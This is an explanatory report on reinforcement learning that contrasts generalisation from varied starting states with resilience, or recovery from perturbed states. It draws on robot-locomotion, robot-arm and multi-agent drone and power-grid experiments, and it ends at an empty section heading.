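# Resilience and generalisation in reinforcement learning: varied starting states versus recovery from unknown perturbed states

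## Background: policies, starting states and disturbances

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that picks the agent's next action based on what the agent observes. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, make simulated bodies walk, fly groups of drones and regulate the voltage of power grids.

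How well a policy does in a test depends partly on the starting state, which designers normally choose. Generalisation is sustained performance from starting states that were absent from training but within a specified range. In use, a shove or a faulty sensor can leave the system in a state that nobody chose, and resilience is regaining good performance from there. To show how the two might be related, this report uses the example of a simulated two-legged robot that learns to walk and begins every attempt standing within a few degrees of upright.

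### The robot as a decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for the robot means the position and velocity of every part of its body. The policy picks an action, which is a set of torques for the joints. The simulator then computes the robot's new state, and the environment gives a reward, which is a single number. The change from one state to the next is called the transition, and it may involve chance.

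Under the Markov assumption, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). If the state includes everything relevant, a robot leaning forward at thirty degrees with a given set of velocities therefore has the same prospects under a given policy whether it lost its balance on its own or somebody pushed it.

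Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a standard benchmark, closely resembles the example. The policy receives 348 numbers describing the body and returns 17 torques. The reward is 5 points for each step on which the torso stays between 1.0 and 2.0 metres above the ground, plus points for forward speed, minus small penalties for large torques and hard contacts. An episode, or one attempt, lasts at most 1,000 steps, which is 15 seconds of simulated time. By default, it ends early if the torso leaves this height range, as it does when the humanoid falls.

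After each episode, the simulator resets the robot to a starting state drawn at random from the initial-state distribution ρ₀, which the designer sets. In *Humanoid*, the torso starts at a height of 1.4 metres, and the simulator adds random noise of at most 0.01 to each position and velocity, which is about half a degree for a joint angle. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) describes a default with somewhat more variation in another family of simulated walkers, where each joint angle varies by up to 0.1 radians, or nearly six degrees, in either direction. The paper still calls these starts nearly deterministic.

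Designers choose these numbers to make a gait easier to learn. They start the walker in a narrow range of states and end the episode when it falls, though walking itself requires neither. This is sensible if the gait is all they want.

### Return, value and the training objective

The agent's aim is to collect reward over a whole episode, so training needs a single score for the episode. That score is the return, the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

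G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards after the first and second actions, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Reda and colleagues used a γ of 0.99, which gives a reward 100 steps away a little over a third of the weight of an immediate reward of the same size.

Discounting greatly reduces how much a fall some way ahead lowers the robot's return. Suppose the robot earns 5 points per step and nothing else. If it stays up for all 1,000 steps, its discounted return is almost exactly 500. If it falls after 100 steps, or a second and a half, its discounted return is already about 317. Without discounting, the two returns would be 5,000 and 500.

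Return is measured for a single episode, while the value function V(s) is the expected return from state s, the average over everything that could happen if the robot were in s and followed its policy from then on. V(s) is defined for every state in the model, including states in which no episode ever starts. For example, the state in which the robot is flat on its back has a low value if the current policy cannot recover from there.

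Training then tries to make the policy's value as high as possible on average over the starting states:

J(π; ρ₀) = E[V(s)], with s drawn from ρ₀

Here π is the policy and E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define this average for any distribution of starting states, and *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses it as the objective of reinforcement learning.

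Two features of J matter for a robot that might fall. The first is that J is an average. Suppose the designer lets episodes continue after a fall and starts one episode in a hundred with the robot on the floor. An upright start is worth 500 under either of two policies, while a floor start is worth 400 under the policy that can get up and 0 under the one that cannot. The first policy scores 499 and the second 495, so being completely unable to get up lowers the score by less than one per cent.

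The other feature of J is that it depends only on what a policy does in the states it visits. For example, two policies that walk identically from every upright start and never fall have the same J, even if one would get up when laid on the floor and the other would only thrash about.

Chi and colleagues note that for processes with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. Such a policy would get up wherever that was possible and rewarded, without walking any worse. But if the starting states cover only a narrow range, J is the same for this policy as for one that is optimal only in the states it reaches from those starts.

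### The agent produces its own training data

A reinforcement-learning agent learns mainly from the states that its own policy visits, so its training data change when the policy changes. An image classifier, by contrast, learns from a fixed set of pictures.

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) used a typical procedure in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*. They ran the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimated how much better or worse each action had turned out than the value function predicted, and shifted the policy towards the better actions. They then repeated these steps with the new policy, which produced a new batch of states.

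Early in training, the walking robot topples almost at once, so its data consist largely of toppling. As its gait improves, it stumbles less often and the data become mostly steady walking, so it gets less practice at anything else. If a fall ends the episode, as in *Humanoid*, the policy never has to choose an action during training while the robot is lying on the ground.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) define on-policy states as those that a trained policy reaches with more than some very small probability when it runs from its ordinary starting states. For a competent walker, these states are a narrow band of postures around the walking cycle.

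Training does reach some states outside this band. Many algorithms add random noise to the actions so that the agent tries ones it would not otherwise choose, and some also learn from stored episodes that earlier, less skilled versions of the policy produced. Chance in the simulator adds limited variety. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a typical simulator is a deterministic program whose only source of noise is an initial random seed, the number that fixes its random choices. An agent trained for long enough on few seeds can memorise what it meets.

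### Imitation, hidden information, teams and robot policies

Some policies learn from demonstrations instead of reward. In imitation learning, an expert performs the task, and the simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. The policy can then drift, because one small mistake takes it to a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes, on average, over T steps. With an error probability of 1 in 10,000 and an episode of 1,000 steps, that is 100 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

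Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learner act, has the expert label the states it reached with the right action, adds those labels to the data and retrains. It is still a standard method, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). The underlying difficulty remains. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to observations absent from the demonstrations, and warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy is in control.

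A second complication is that agents often cannot observe the full state. A robot's sensors may measure its joint angles but miss the patch of ice under its foot, so the latest reading alone is a poor basis for action. Santana describes two common aids. The policy can receive several recent observations together, or it can use a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past from step to step. Either method may allow the policy to infer that something has just gone wrong.

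Several agents may also have to act together, as when drones divide a set of destinations among themselves. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies a cooperative setting in which each agent has its own partial observations and acts on its own history. The agents' combined actions determine what happens next, and all agents share one reward. The objective is still the expected return from ρ₀, but π is now the team's joint policy.

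Much current work on robot arms uses vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes two examples: RT-2, which transferred knowledge from a model trained on web data to robot control, and the π₀ family (a product name, unrelated to the symbol for a policy). Most of these models learn from demonstrations that pair images, instructions and action sequences (*LA4VLA*, 2026), so they are also prone to drift. They typically predict a short chunk of actions at a time (*RL²-VLA*, 2026). A robot that carries out a whole chunk before looking again cannot respond to a knock that comes halfway through.

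### The robot trips

Suppose the walking robot has finished training and walks well. In mid-stride, its left foot catches on a cable for a fraction of a second. When the foot slips free, the robot is pitching forward with one leg trailing behind it, and a moment later it falls to the floor.

When a cable snags a walking robot's foot, the snag is a disturbance, an event outside the nominal task that changes where the agent ends up. Robustness is the ability to keep performing while a disturbance is still acting, for instance while the cable still holds the foot. The robot's state when the cable releases the foot is the perturbed state. After that, conditions are ordinary, with the same body, physics and policy. Only the state is unfamiliar, because no reset ever put the robot there and it seldom or never got there by walking.

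Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their simulated walker walked very well from upright starts close to its normal gait, but small perturbations made it fall, and it could not get up. They concluded that policies trained in the usual way are "good only where they tend to visit during training". This result comes from one set of simple policies on benchmarks from 2017, with narrow starts and early termination, so it doesn't show whether later policies have the same defect. The usual tests do little to settle the question. Liu, Zhang and Lu (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, observe that existing benchmarks for robot manipulation still mainly measure success from predefined initial states, although real work involves failed grasps, collisions and objects that move when they should not.

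An engineer with a walking robot is likely to have results from thousands of episodes, each started from a slightly different upright posture and nearly all successful. If the motors are strong enough for some policy to lift the robot off the floor, do these results give good reason to expect that the tested policy will get it up?

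## Generalisation across known starting states

An engineer who has run thousands of successful episodes has measured how often the policy succeeds from starting states that the simulator draws from ρ₀. This tests generalisation only if the engineer specifies the distribution or range in advance, trains the policy on some draws from it and tests it on others.

Zhang and colleagues kept the two sets apart by splitting random seeds. The simulator turns each seed into a starting state, so they trained on between 1 and 100 seeds and tested on 100 different ones. Their generalisation error is the difference between two averages:

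E = (average return from training starts) − (average return from test starts)

A policy can perform badly and still have a generalisation gap of zero, because the gap is only the difference between its training and test performance. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. The gap can also be small because the test starts happen to be easier than the training ones. They recommend judging a policy mainly by its test performance, with the gap as a supplement.

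The number of training starts a policy needs depends heavily on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, about ten were enough for swinging up a two-link pendulum, and five for throwing a ball into a box whose position varied. When there were five boxes and the policy had to hit the right one, it still overfitted with 100 training starts.

A held-out test can be very strong evidence about the range of starting states it covers. If the walking robot succeeds from all 3,000 independent held-out starts, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 starts drawn from ρ₀, but this bound does not apply to other starting distributions.

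### Three kinds of variation

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for tests that vary quite different things. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tabulated the settings of earlier studies, and the differences are easy to see side by side. For a robot that trains from postures within three degrees of upright, the cases would be:

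- Fresh samples from the same distribution: the tester uses new postures, also within three degrees.
- A widened range along a known axis: the tester tilts the robot by up to 15 degrees.
- Changed dynamics or appearance: the postures stay within three degrees, but the floor is more slippery, the torso is heavier or, if the robot has a camera, the walls are a different colour.

Success in one case is weak evidence of success in the others. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) studies changed dynamics with six simulated control tasks, each in three versions. In the fixed version, a reset changes only the state. In the random version, each reset also draws physical parameters from a range around their default values, and in the extreme version it draws them from intervals just outside that range. For a two-legged runner, for example, the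 default friction is 0.8, the random range is 0.5 to 1.1, and the extreme ranges are 0.2 to 0.5 and 1.1 to 1.4.

Packer and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policies succeeded in 78.2 per cent of episodes when training and testing both used the fixed version, and in 70.6 per cent when both used the random version. Across the three pairings in which the test went beyond the training parameters, the geometric mean of the success rates was 48.4 per cent. On a one-legged hopping robot, the same three figures were 85.5, 39.7 and 10.4 per cent. The size of the drop partly reflects the parameter ranges, which Packer and colleagues picked by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

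Changes in dynamics can also last for different lengths of time. Zhao and colleagues varied the body mass, wind, friction and gravity of a simulated walker in two ways. When they drew new values once per episode and held them constant, the average return of PPO policies fell from 3,725 with no variation to 2,462 at the widest setting in their comparison. When they drew new values at every time step, it fell from 3,756 to 2,529. The losses are about the same, but the walker spends a whole episode in one environment with fixed physics only in the first experiment.

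### The contextual MDP

The usual model for a collection of such environments is the contextual Markov decision process, or contextual MDP. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced it in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* for problems whose dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden parameter that never changes. Their example was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device.

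Kirk and colleagues give a more general definition, in which the policy may or may not observe this parameter. The full state has two parts, an underlying state s′ and a context c. For the robot, s′ might be its posture and velocities, and c the friction of the floor. At reset, the simulator draws c from a distribution p(c) and then draws s′ from p(s′ | c). After that, s′ changes from step to step, while c stays the same until the next reset.

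The context can affect the rewards, the physics, the starting posture and what the policy observes. Only the set of available actions has to stay the same. In zero-shot policy transfer, the policy trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another, with no further training on the test contexts. In Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates, the context is the level's seed. Researchers usually train on 200 levels and test on the full distribution.

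A context in this sense stays fixed throughout an episode, so friction that changes halfway through is not one. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) extends the model to such cases by letting the context change at random during the episode.

### Reducing every context to a starting state

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) show in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* that a slippery floor and a tilted starting posture are formally the same kind of challenge if the Markov assumption holds for what the policy observes, and not only for the full state. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already noted that when the policy can observe the context fully, the first state determines the whole task.

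1. Let φ(s) be the observation that the policy receives in state s. If observations are Markov, rewards R and transitions T depend on the state only through φ(s), so R(s, a) = R(φ(s), a) and T(s, a) = T(φ(s), a) for every action a.
2. Any part of the context that affects rewards or transitions must therefore show up in the observation. Otherwise the same observation and action could have different consequences in different contexts.
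3. The simulator sets the context at reset and never changes it, so this information is already present in the first observation, φ(s₀).
4. Now treat the observations as the states of a new decision process, with ŝ = φ(s). This process has one reward function and one set of transition rules for all contexts, because whatever distinguished the contexts is now part of ŝ.
5. The context now affects only where an episode begins. The new starting distribution is p̂(ŝ₀) = ∫ p(c) p̂(ŝ₀ | c) dc, which is the average over contexts of the starts that each one produces. Training on a limited set of contexts means training from a limited set of starts, and a new context is simply a new starting state.

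Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate this with Four Rooms, a grid world in which an agent must go through doorways to reach a goal. The context is the positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent's start. The policy sees an image of the whole grid at every step, so in the rewritten process, moving a doorway changes only the image from which the episode starts. The dynamics seem to change, since a step that used to take the agent into the next room now runs it into a wall, but the rule that walls block movement is the same everywhere.

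The same applies to the walking robot if it can sense friction. A designer could add the floor's friction to the 348 numbers that the *Humanoid* policy receives. An episode on ice would then start with an unusual 349th number.

Without a friction sensor, this argument fails at the second step. The first observation is the same on ice as on concrete, and the policy can distinguish them only by taking a step and observing the result. Friction is still part of the simulator's starting state under Kirk and colleagues' definition, but the policy cannot observe it directly.

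The reduction also does not make the problem easier, as Weltevrede and colleagues stress. In one of their experiments, an agent had to reach the centre of a small cross-shaped grid in four training contexts, each with its own starting position and background colour. A PPO agent learned all four perfectly, but it did not reliably succeed from the same positions when the background was white. The reduction redescribes this change in appearance as four new starting states, which does not improve the agent's performance.

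Generalisation and resilience can't be separated by saying that the first concerns new environments and the second new states, because the same change can be described as either. An icy floor is a new environment with different dynamics if the designer treats friction as a parameter, and a new starting state if the designer treats it as a state coordinate, but the robot slips in the same way. Any real difference between the two abilities can't depend on this choice of notation. Weltevrede and colleagues instead distinguish starting states that some policy could have reached during training from those that no policy could have reached, as a later section discusses.

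Distinguishing the three kinds of variation is still useful in practice because it shows what the tester changed. Two experiments show how much results can depend on the size of the change.

### Wider starts for a throwing arm, 2018

Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies on the default range of starting states in Thrower, a simulated task in which the agent throws a ball into a box. At test time they multiplied the starting state by a factor m, so the test range included the whole training range and extended beyond it. The table gives the average return over 100 test seeds, and returns closer to zero are better.

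| Training seeds | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −95.5 | −97.2 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −77.9 | −78.4 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.6 | −54.7 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −53.7 | −54.1 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −49.2 | −51.4 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

With 100 training seeds, a twentyfold wider range made almost no difference, and a hundredfold wider range lowered performance by about nine points. Increasing the number of training seeds from one to 100 had a much larger effect, raising performance by about 51 points at the default range.

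These results are reassuring about widened starts, but they come from a single task in which the agent doesn't have to balance. Multiplying the starting noise in *Humanoid* by 20 would vary joint angles by up to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Multiplying it by 100 would vary them by up to about 57 degrees, and many of those postures would probably make a walker fall before it took a step. The effect of a multiplier depends on the task, so testers have to choose the range for each one.

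### Shifted objects for a robot arm, 2026

In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (August 2026), Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues reported a similar test of a much more capable kind of policy. They fine-tuned π0.5, a broadly pretrained vision-language-action model, to imitate a single demonstration of each task. They then froze the model and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that modifies the model's proposed movements. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 50 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

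The position test used three tasks for a simulated arm: putting two cans in a basket, putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, and putting two moka pots on a stove. Before each attempt, the simulator moved the relevant objects to random points within 5, 10 or 20 centimetres of their usual places and turned them slightly. It rejected any placement in which an object was out of view, tipping over or touching something else. Each policy attempted each task 50 times at each distance, and Kowshik and colleagues averaged the success rates over three training runs.

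| Largest shift | One demonstration | One demonstration, then reinforcement learning | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10.4% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| 10 cm | 6.4% | 35.6% | 63.3% |
| 20 cm | 2.2% | 14.2% | 24.7% |

From the usual starting positions, the policy trained with reinforcement learning had averaged a success rate of about 86 per cent on these tasks. A shift of at most 10 centimetres reduced that rate by more than half, even though the objects, the goal and the physics were the same.

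Kowshik and colleagues attribute the one-demonstration policy's deficit against the 50-demonstration policy to state coverage. One demonstration and the practice around it take the arm through far fewer states than 50 demonstrations do. They add that this gap becomes the main constraint at larger shifts. The result at 10 centimetres fits that claim, as the deficit grows from about 16 points to 28. At 20 centimetres it shrinks to about 11, as both policies fail most of the time. A further experiment supports the coverage explanation more directly. When they gradually widened the starting positions during reinforcement learning, the policy made up most of the deficit without more demonstrations.

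Coverage can't fully explain these results, though. On the bowl task, the policy with reinforcement learning did better at every distance, with 88.7 per cent against 59.3 at 5 centimetres and 70.0 against 45.3 at 10, even though it was trained on one demonstration of that task and the other policy on 50. The averages also don't show that imitation generalises better than reinforcement learning, because the two policies differ in both training method and number of demonstrations.

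The same study also compared changes in appearance with changes in position. On five tasks, the policy with reinforcement learning averaged 88.7 per cent under ordinary conditions and fell only to 82.0 per cent when the objects changed in colour, texture or size. When two objects swapped places, it failed every time. Kowshik and colleagues explain that a swap calls for a different approach and order of grasping, which the policy had never learned. Difficulty seems to depend more on how far the required behaviour differs from what the policy has practised than on the type of change.

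### What makes a starting state "known"

The starting states in all these tests are "known" in the sense that the designer could name what varies, and over what range, before the first trial. The policy may never have trained on any of the tested values. For example, a moka pot eight centimetres to the left of its usual place is a known start because the designer specified a range of 10 centimetres in every direction, even if no pot ever stood on that spot in training.

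A rule can also define the range of starting states. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested policies in a grid world of connected rooms. The researchers ran a pretrained policy 100 times in each environment to find out which rooms it could reach, then started the policy under test from ten random positions in each of those rooms. Success from a new position often required a substantially different strategy. The positions still count as known starting states, because the procedure fixed the set of possible positions before the test began.

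A known starting state can be as difficult as the designer chooses. The engineer could program the simulator to begin some episodes with the robot lying face down, each joint within 0.1 radians of straight. Getting up would then be an ordinary test of generalisation, and the present policy might fail it every time. But the engineer's actual range covers only a few degrees of tilt, so thousands of successes within it are very little evidence of how the policy would handle a robot on the floor. The robot's posture after it trips on the cable depends on its speed, the point in its stride and how the policy reacts while the foot is caught, and nobody has specified a range for those postures.

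## Resilience: recovery after a disturbance has ended

A resilience test starts from the state in which an accident leaves the agent, such as the walking robot's state when the cable releases its foot, rather than from a state in a specified range. Li and colleagues formalised this idea as an objective for teams of cooperating agents and tested it on a large scale. Ecologists and control engineers had already used the word "resilience", but not always to mean recovery.

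### The word in ecology and control engineering

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) separated two properties that ecologists had treated as one. According to a summary by Psych Safety, Holling defined stability as the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. Resilience was the ability to absorb change and persist. Gunderson (2000) describes it as the amount of disturbance a system can absorb without changing state, where a change of state means something like a forest turning into grassland, not a single transition in a decision process.

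Getting up after a fall is therefore closer to what Holling called stability. Holling's later term "engineering resilience" fits better. A book extract on AbeBooks defines it as the speed of return to a steady state after a perturbation.

In the control engineering paper *Disentangling Resilience from Robustness*, Zhu and Başar (2024) use "robustness" for withstanding events that designers anticipated, such as sensor noise. Resilience matters once an event has got past the system's defences and performance has dropped. The event may be one that nobody foresaw, or designers may have known about it but found it too rare or too expensive to prevent. Zhu and Başar compare resilience to the body's fight against a virus after infection.

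Their simplest model has a working mode W and a failure mode F. Robustness means a low probability φ_WF of moving from W to F, and resilience means a high probability φ_FW of moving back. If both probabilities stay the same from step to step, the long-run share of time in failure is:

φ_WF / (φ_WF + φ_FW)

For example, a system with φ_WF = 0.01 and φ_FW = 0.1 spends about 9 per cent of its time in failure. Halving φ_WF or doubling φ_FW would cut this to just under 5 per cent, so designers can sometimes choose which of the two to change. Zhu and Başar give the example of an infrastructure network with a fixed budget. If the expected disaster is severe, the best plan is to build a minimal network and keep most of the money for rebuilding, whereas if it is mild, most of the money should go into building a sturdy network at the start.

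### The robustness and resilience objectives

Li and colleagues complain that research on cooperating agents often uses the two words interchangeably. They separate them with two variants of the usual objective:

J_robust(π) = E[ Σ γᵗrₜ | s₀, π, u ], with u drawn from U and s₀ from ρ₀

J_resilience(π) = E[ Σ γᵗrₜ | sᵤ, π ], with u drawn from U and sᵤ from ρᵤ

As before, π is the policy, ρ₀ the initial-state distribution, γ the discount factor and E the expected value, here under the conditions listed after the vertical bar. The other symbols are:

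- U is the set of possible disturbances, with a probability for each, and u is one disturbance from that set.
- s₀ is an ordinary starting state, and sᵤ is a perturbed state that u leaves behind. ρᵤ is the distribution of such perturbed states.
- rₜ is the reward at step t. The sum Σ starts at t = 0 in J_robust. In J_resilience it starts at tᵤ, the step at which the policy takes over in the perturbed state.

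In J_robust, u appears after the bar because the disturbance keeps acting while the policy collects its rewards. In J_resilience, the disturbance only determines the state in which the episode begins, and conditions are normal after that. J_robust would measure how well the robot walks with the cable still around its foot, whereas J_resilience would measure everything it does after the cable has come off.

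If the discount exponent t counts steps from the start of the original episode, a recovery that begins late gets much less weight than the same recovery beginning at step 0. Restarting the count at the perturbed state avoids this.

Li and colleagues use a city's power grid to illustrate robustness and resilience. The grid is robust if it stays stable despite everyday sensor noise, voltage fluctuations and changes in local demand, although even a small disturbance can briefly degrade performance and require some recovery. An earthquake or a major short circuit may black out large areas. In that case, robustness is how much of the service survives, and resilience is how well the grid stabilises and resumes operation afterwards.

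They describe resilience as "a practically grounded form of generalization". They say generalisation tests vary the starting states or dynamics within limits that the designer sets or randomises during training. Perturbed states come from real disturbances and often lie beyond those limits, but nothing in the formula requires sᵤ to be unusual. A very weak disturbance would leave the robot in a posture that it passes through in every stride, and J_resilience would still count what follows as recovery.

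### One ability without the other

Li and colleagues show with simulated quadrotor drones that a team can have either ability without the other.

One pair of drones was resilient but not robust. Each drone had to fly to its own goal while small errors, chosen to mislead the policy, corrupted its observations. Both drones reached roughly the right area but kept drifting off target. When the errors stopped and a new episode began from the resulting state, the drones flew to their goals about as well as usual.

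Another pair was robust but not resilient. These drones shared a goal, and the disturbance made the obstacles larger and more numerous. They still got there, with minor collisions. The recovery test then removed the disturbance and began from the state they had reached, which was much closer to the goal than their usual starts. One drone accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and both then struggled to settle at the goal. (The appendix that describes these flights has the two labels the wrong way round, but the definitions in the main text settle which is which.)

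Li and colleagues attribute the overshooting to state aliasing. The drones' recent observations closely resembled ones from training but required a slightly different response, and the policy did not distinguish them.

A perturbed state can cause failure even when it looks easy. The overshooting drones had less distance to cover than usual, but they failed because they had not been trained to start so close to the goal. An engineer could have found this weakness without any disturbance by placing the drones near the goal at reset.

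### The experiments

The full study consists of 82,620 tests on 18 simulated tasks. Six tasks involve a pair of robot hands doing things such as stacking blocks or throwing an object from one hand to the other. Six involve groups of quadrotors, three involve road traffic, and three involve voltage control in power networks with 6 to 38 agents. Li and colleagues call the environments "real-world" because the simulators model actual robots or draw on real traffic and grid data.

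The researchers used three algorithms. MADDPG learns from stored experience and adds random noise to its actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO are multi-agent versions of PPO. The researchers trained teams without disturbances, first with default settings and then changing one of 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) at a time. This produced 34 configurations, which they trained on each of 18 tasks with five random seeds. They tested each trained team once under ordinary conditions, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience, for a total of 82,620 tests.

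The 13 disturbances were:

| What changes | Forms of disturbance | Agents affected | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise; the most misleading error at each step; errors from an attacker trained for the purpose | All agents slightly, or one agent more strongly | 6 |
| Actions | Random actions; the worst action at each step; actions from an attacker trained for the purpose | All agents slightly, or one agent more strongly | 6 |
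| Environment | Different task parameters, such as the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity | All agents | 1 |

Li and colleagues produced perturbed states by running each trained team under a disturbance and recording the state it reached. They then started a new episode from that state, without the disturbance, and measured the return.

**Ordinary performance and resilience.** Teams that did better under ordinary conditions were usually more resilient too, especially to disturbances affecting observations or the environment. For environmental disturbances, the correlation was above 0.95. The link weakened as disturbances became more severe, with a correlation of 0.76 between severity and the strength of the link. Li and colleagues measured severity by how much a disturbance reduced performance. Robustness and resilience were also only weakly correlated under large disturbances.

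This pattern is unsurprising given the definition. After a mild disturbance, a team is still close to its on-policy states, so the recovery test measures nearly the same behaviour as the ordinary one. A severe disturbance can leave the team in states where it has had little or no practice. Even a correlation of 0.95 means only that the better teams still outperform the worse ones after a disturbance. All of them could lose half their return without changing the correlation.

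**Different disturbances.** Resilience after one type of disturbance was a poor guide to resilience after another. In an analysis of variance, Li and colleagues found significantly lower correlations between disturbances to observations, actions and the environment than within each of these categories (p < 0.001). This supports a somewhat weaker claim than their description of the categories as "uncorrelated". Correlations were also lower between disturbances that affect one agent and those that affect all agents than within each of these two groups (p < 0.05).

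The algorithms did not differ significantly in overall resilience, but MADDPG did better after disturbances to actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO did better after disturbances to observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the noise in its actions during training, which would have given its teams practice with faulty actions.

**Hyperparameters.** In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a hyperparameter had more effect than changing the algorithm. The main recommendations are:

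- Save the best version of the policy from any point in training instead of the last one (early stopping).
- Set a higher learning rate for the critic, the network that estimates values, than for the actor, the network that picks actions.
- Use Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU, two functions that determine how each unit of a neural network responds to its input.
- Encourage more exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO, which takes the team through a wider range of states.
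- Turn off GAE, a common way of estimating how good an action was, and PopArt, which rescales value estimates.
- Let agents share one network only if they all have the same role.

Turning off GAE does not always help. On two standard locomotion tasks outside the main study, it reduced MAPPO's return from 12,256 to 8,253 on one and from 19,273 to 6,629 on the other. Li and colleagues suggest that GAE works well with the frequent, predictable rewards of those tasks but not with the more erratic rewards of their own. In their regression on combinations of settings, turning off GAE also had a significantly negative weight for resilience, even though it had helped on average when it was the only change.

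The average improvements from tuning were large:

| Change | Ordinary performance | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 2.85% | 13.62% | 2.48% |
| Best settings for each task | 52.60% | 34.78% | 60.34% |
| Best settings, with ERNIE | 89.43% | 65.83% | 82.96% |

ERNIE is an existing training method designed to make teams robust. Its row compares ERNIE with the best settings to ERNIE with the default ones.

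These percentages probably overstate what an engineer would gain. Li and colleagues chose the settings for each task that had the best combined score for ordinary performance, robustness and resilience, then reported improvements in the same three scores. Because the scores are noisy, part of the advantage of the highest one is luck. Early stopping has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it keeps the version of the policy with the highest sum of the three scores. Testing the selected policies on new disturbances would show how much of the improvement is real.

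### What the resilience score measures

J_resilience is a reasonable first measure of recovery, but a high score can mean several other things.

The score measures return, so a policy can score well without recovering. Suppose the walking robot earns 5 points per step upright and 2.5 points per step crawling, and consider two policies that start on the floor. Policy A lies still for 500 steps, then gets up and walks for another 500. Policy B crawls for all 1,000 steps. Without discounting, both collect 2,500 points. With a γ of 0.99, A scores about 3 and B about 250, even though B never gets up. The score also doesn't measure how long recovery takes or whether performance returns to its previous level. Zhu and Başar, in contrast, recommend objectives that capture the time a system spends in failure.

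A fast walker also collects more reward than a slow one after getting up. Skill at the task may therefore explain part of the correlation between ordinary performance and resilience, because it raises both scores even when agents recover equally well.

The average also includes states from which no policy could recover, such as a drone falling too fast and too close to the ground to be saved. Suppose full recovery scores 500 points and failure scores 0. A policy that recovers fully in 60 per cent of cases averages 300, whether the other 40 per cent were unrecoverable or a better policy would have succeeded in them. J_resilience cannot distinguish these two situations, because it does not require the perturbed states to be recoverable.

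A more serious problem for comparisons is that each policy partly determines the perturbed states it has to recover from. The notation ρᵤ refers only to the disturbance, but in the experiments the team under test was also acting during the disturbance. For example, a sure-footed walking policy might stagger but not fall when the cable catches the robot's foot. Its recovery test would start with the robot on its feet, and it would score nearly 500. A clumsier policy might fall, get up after 50 steps and score about 300. The sure-footed policy would seem more resilient because of its robustness, even if it could never get up from the floor.

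The drones that overshot their goal may show the opposite effect. They seem to have handled the extra obstacles well and so started their recovery test close to the goal, an unfamiliar position that then hurt their performance.

One reason to let each policy produce its own perturbed states is that, in operation, a policy has to recover from the situations it gets into. An engineer choosing between two policies may therefore care most about recovery measured this way. But this measurement cannot show which policy recovers better from the same state.

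Finally, some of the "disturbances" are varied starts. For the robot hands, the environmental disturbance covers nine parameters, six of which vary the positions, rotations or velocities at the beginning of an episode. Testing a policy on such variation tests generalisation in the sense of the previous section. For the quadrotors, the parameters include the length of the episode and the reward for collisions, which can change a team's score even if it flies the same way. These problems affect only one of the 13 disturbances, but it is the one for which ordinary performance and resilience had a correlation above 0.95, so that figure is weak evidence that ordinary performance predicts recovery from accidents.

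### Other meanings of "resilience" in reinforcement learning

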